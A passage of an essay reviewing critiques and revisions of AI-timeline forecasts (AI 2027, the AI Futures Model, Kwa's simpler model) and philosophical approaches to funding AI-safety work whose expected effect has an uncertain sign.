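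Another of the forecast's checks used too narrow a range. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors fitted an S-shaped curve to scores on a research engineering test and assumed that scores would level off at 2.0. They reported that limits between 1.75 and 2.25 made little difference. But they were forecasting when AI would score 1.5, and every limit they tried was above that. With a limit of 1.4, AI would never reach 1.5. As titotal also found, the simulation used the forecasters' own guesses for the date AI would reach that score instead of the fitted curve.

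The historical data barely constrain the curve's shape. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to the 11 available data points, and both fitted well, but by 2030 one gives an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal, paid a $500 bounty for the errors and agreed to correct several of them, including a widely shared graph that didn't match their simulation. They still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They argued that a forecast has to include important influences even without data on them, and called theirs the least bad model available. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomed the substance of the critique but argued that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

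The main disagreement is over what an infinite time horizon means. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect AI eventually to outperform people on tasks of every length, which implies an infinite horizon. They also think going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. titotal replied that, on the median curve, AI would go from 1,000-year to 10,000-year tasks in about five weeks, too little time for computing power, data or staff to change much. Another physicist, commenting on the group's later work, pointed out that chess engines play far better than any person without solving infinitely long puzzles.

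AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the simulation in December. With median inputs, the predicted date of a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of the five years came from predicting that AI would speed up AI research less, partly because the old model had left out diminishing returns and contained a bug. Another year came from including the computing power needed for experiments in the model. New estimates of the inputs, including slower growth in computing power and staff, accounted for the other two. The group reported that better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had.

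AI Futures Project also published a sensitivity analysis and put the five most influential inputs at the top of the model's website. But the old dispute remains in the input for how quickly doublings speed up. Thomas Kwa of METR, the research organisation that measures time horizons, points out in the note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that this input can move the predicted date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049.

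Kwa's alternative has eight inputs instead of 33 and doesn't use time horizons. Its two most influential inputs are how fast software improvements become harder to find and how much more capable AI has to become to automate a larger share of the work. The other six have modest effects. The predicted date falls after 2036 only if both influential inputs are unfavourable. The prediction is this stable partly because of assumptions that no input varies. Kwa ruled out accelerating time horizons, a deliberately conservative choice, and assumed that a large increase in computing power can always make up for a shortage of researchers.

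### Acting on an unstable sign

A funder who has done all of this may still find that the model gives an expected loss with one set of inputs and an expected gain with another, equally defensible set. People disagree about what the funder should do in that case.

One answer is to follow the mean anyway. The funder has to decide, and refusing the programme also has consequences. If the funder's best estimate of the expected effect on the risk of catastrophe is −0.47 points, following any other rule means accepting a higher expected risk. Uncertainty about the estimate is no objection, because the mean already accounts for it.

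That argument is strong if the distribution expresses what the funder believes. But much of the expected loss in the two-term model comes from draws beyond the stated ranges. Another person with the same evidence could also choose the lower range for risk per year lost and get an expected gain of 0.50 points. If the funder has no reason to prefer one range to the other, strictly following the mean still relies on an arbitrary choice.

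Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 that donors should not take such estimates literally. They should combine each estimate with a prior, as the Oxford Prioritisation Project later did. With a normal prior centred on zero and a normal error, the adjusted estimate is

$$\text{estimate}\times\frac{\text{variance of the prior}}{\text{variance of the prior}+\text{variance of the error}}.$$

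In 2006, the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described a related reason for caution, which they called the optimizer's curse. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high. If ten programmes all have a true effect of zero, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the programme with the highest estimate will appear, on average, to reduce risk by 0.77 points.

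Discounting works well for ranking projects that can't do harm, but when the sign of a project's net effect is unstable, the result depends on what the funder discounts. If the funder applies Karnofsky's formula to the net effect, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points for the prior and 3.5 for the error, the expected loss shrinks from 0.47 points to 0.01. If the funder instead adjusts benefit and harm separately, using for each a lognormal prior with a median of 0.1 points and a σ of 1, the mean benefit falls to 0.34 points. The mean harm, which was less certain, falls much further, to 0.20, so the programme has an expected gain of 0.14 points.

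The second procedure approves the programme because its harm is hard to estimate, which is a poor reason to approve anything that might contribute to human extinction. Defenders of discounting can answer that most projects with speculative harms turn out not to be catastrophic, and that the prior should reflect this. But nobody has a record of past projects that did or didn't cause an AI catastrophe, so the prior is at least as fragile as the estimate it corrects.

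Others conclude that the sign is unknown. The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished two kinds of cluelessness in a 2016 paper. In the simpler kind, any action, even helping someone across a road, might lead to disaster but is just as likely to prevent one, and it seems reasonable to let these possibilities cancel. In the harder kind, there are specific reasons to expect large effects in each direction and no evident way to weigh them. Safety work that might shorten the time before AI arrives is plausibly an example. Greaves explored the idea that a reasonable person in such cases has a set of probability distributions instead of one. If the programme's expected value is positive under some of these distributions and negative under others, as it is under the two ranges for risk per year lost, the person has no reason to consider the programme better or worse in expectation than not running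 it.

Anthony DiGiovanni extended this argument in a series of essays in 2025. He argued that people are unaware of many ways their actions could affect the far future, so they can't list all the possibilities a single distribution would have to cover. Froolow's missing dates are a small example. If most of the important considerations are missing, making the listed inputs more precise does little to establish the sign. DiGiovanni concluded that concern for everyone's welfare, by itself, gives little guidance about what to do.

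This conclusion applies to almost everything. Doing nothing also affects the far future in unknown ways, so a clueless funder has no more reason to reject the programme than to run it. The philosopher Adam Elga raised a more technical problem in 2010. Suppose one programme removes 1.5 points of risk if a speed-up of AI is harmless and adds one point if it isn't, while a second adds one point if the speed-up is harmless and removes 1.5 if it isn't. Running both is certain to remove half a point. But a person whose probability that the speed-up is harmless ranges from 10% to 80% may reject each programme when it is offered, since each looks harmful at one end of that range. Defenders answer that such a person can consider the two programmes together and plan to run both.

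Someone who accepts cluelessness about the programme might still agree to study it. Learning the exact risk per year lost is worth 0.23 points with the original range and 0.016 points with the lower one, so a study that takes little enough researcher time is worthwhile under either distribution. At mean productivity, the smaller figure still equals about 130 researcher-years. DiGiovanni's argument also applies to the study, because it could have effects that nobody has listed. For example, a published finding that lost time does little harm might encourage AI companies to hurry.
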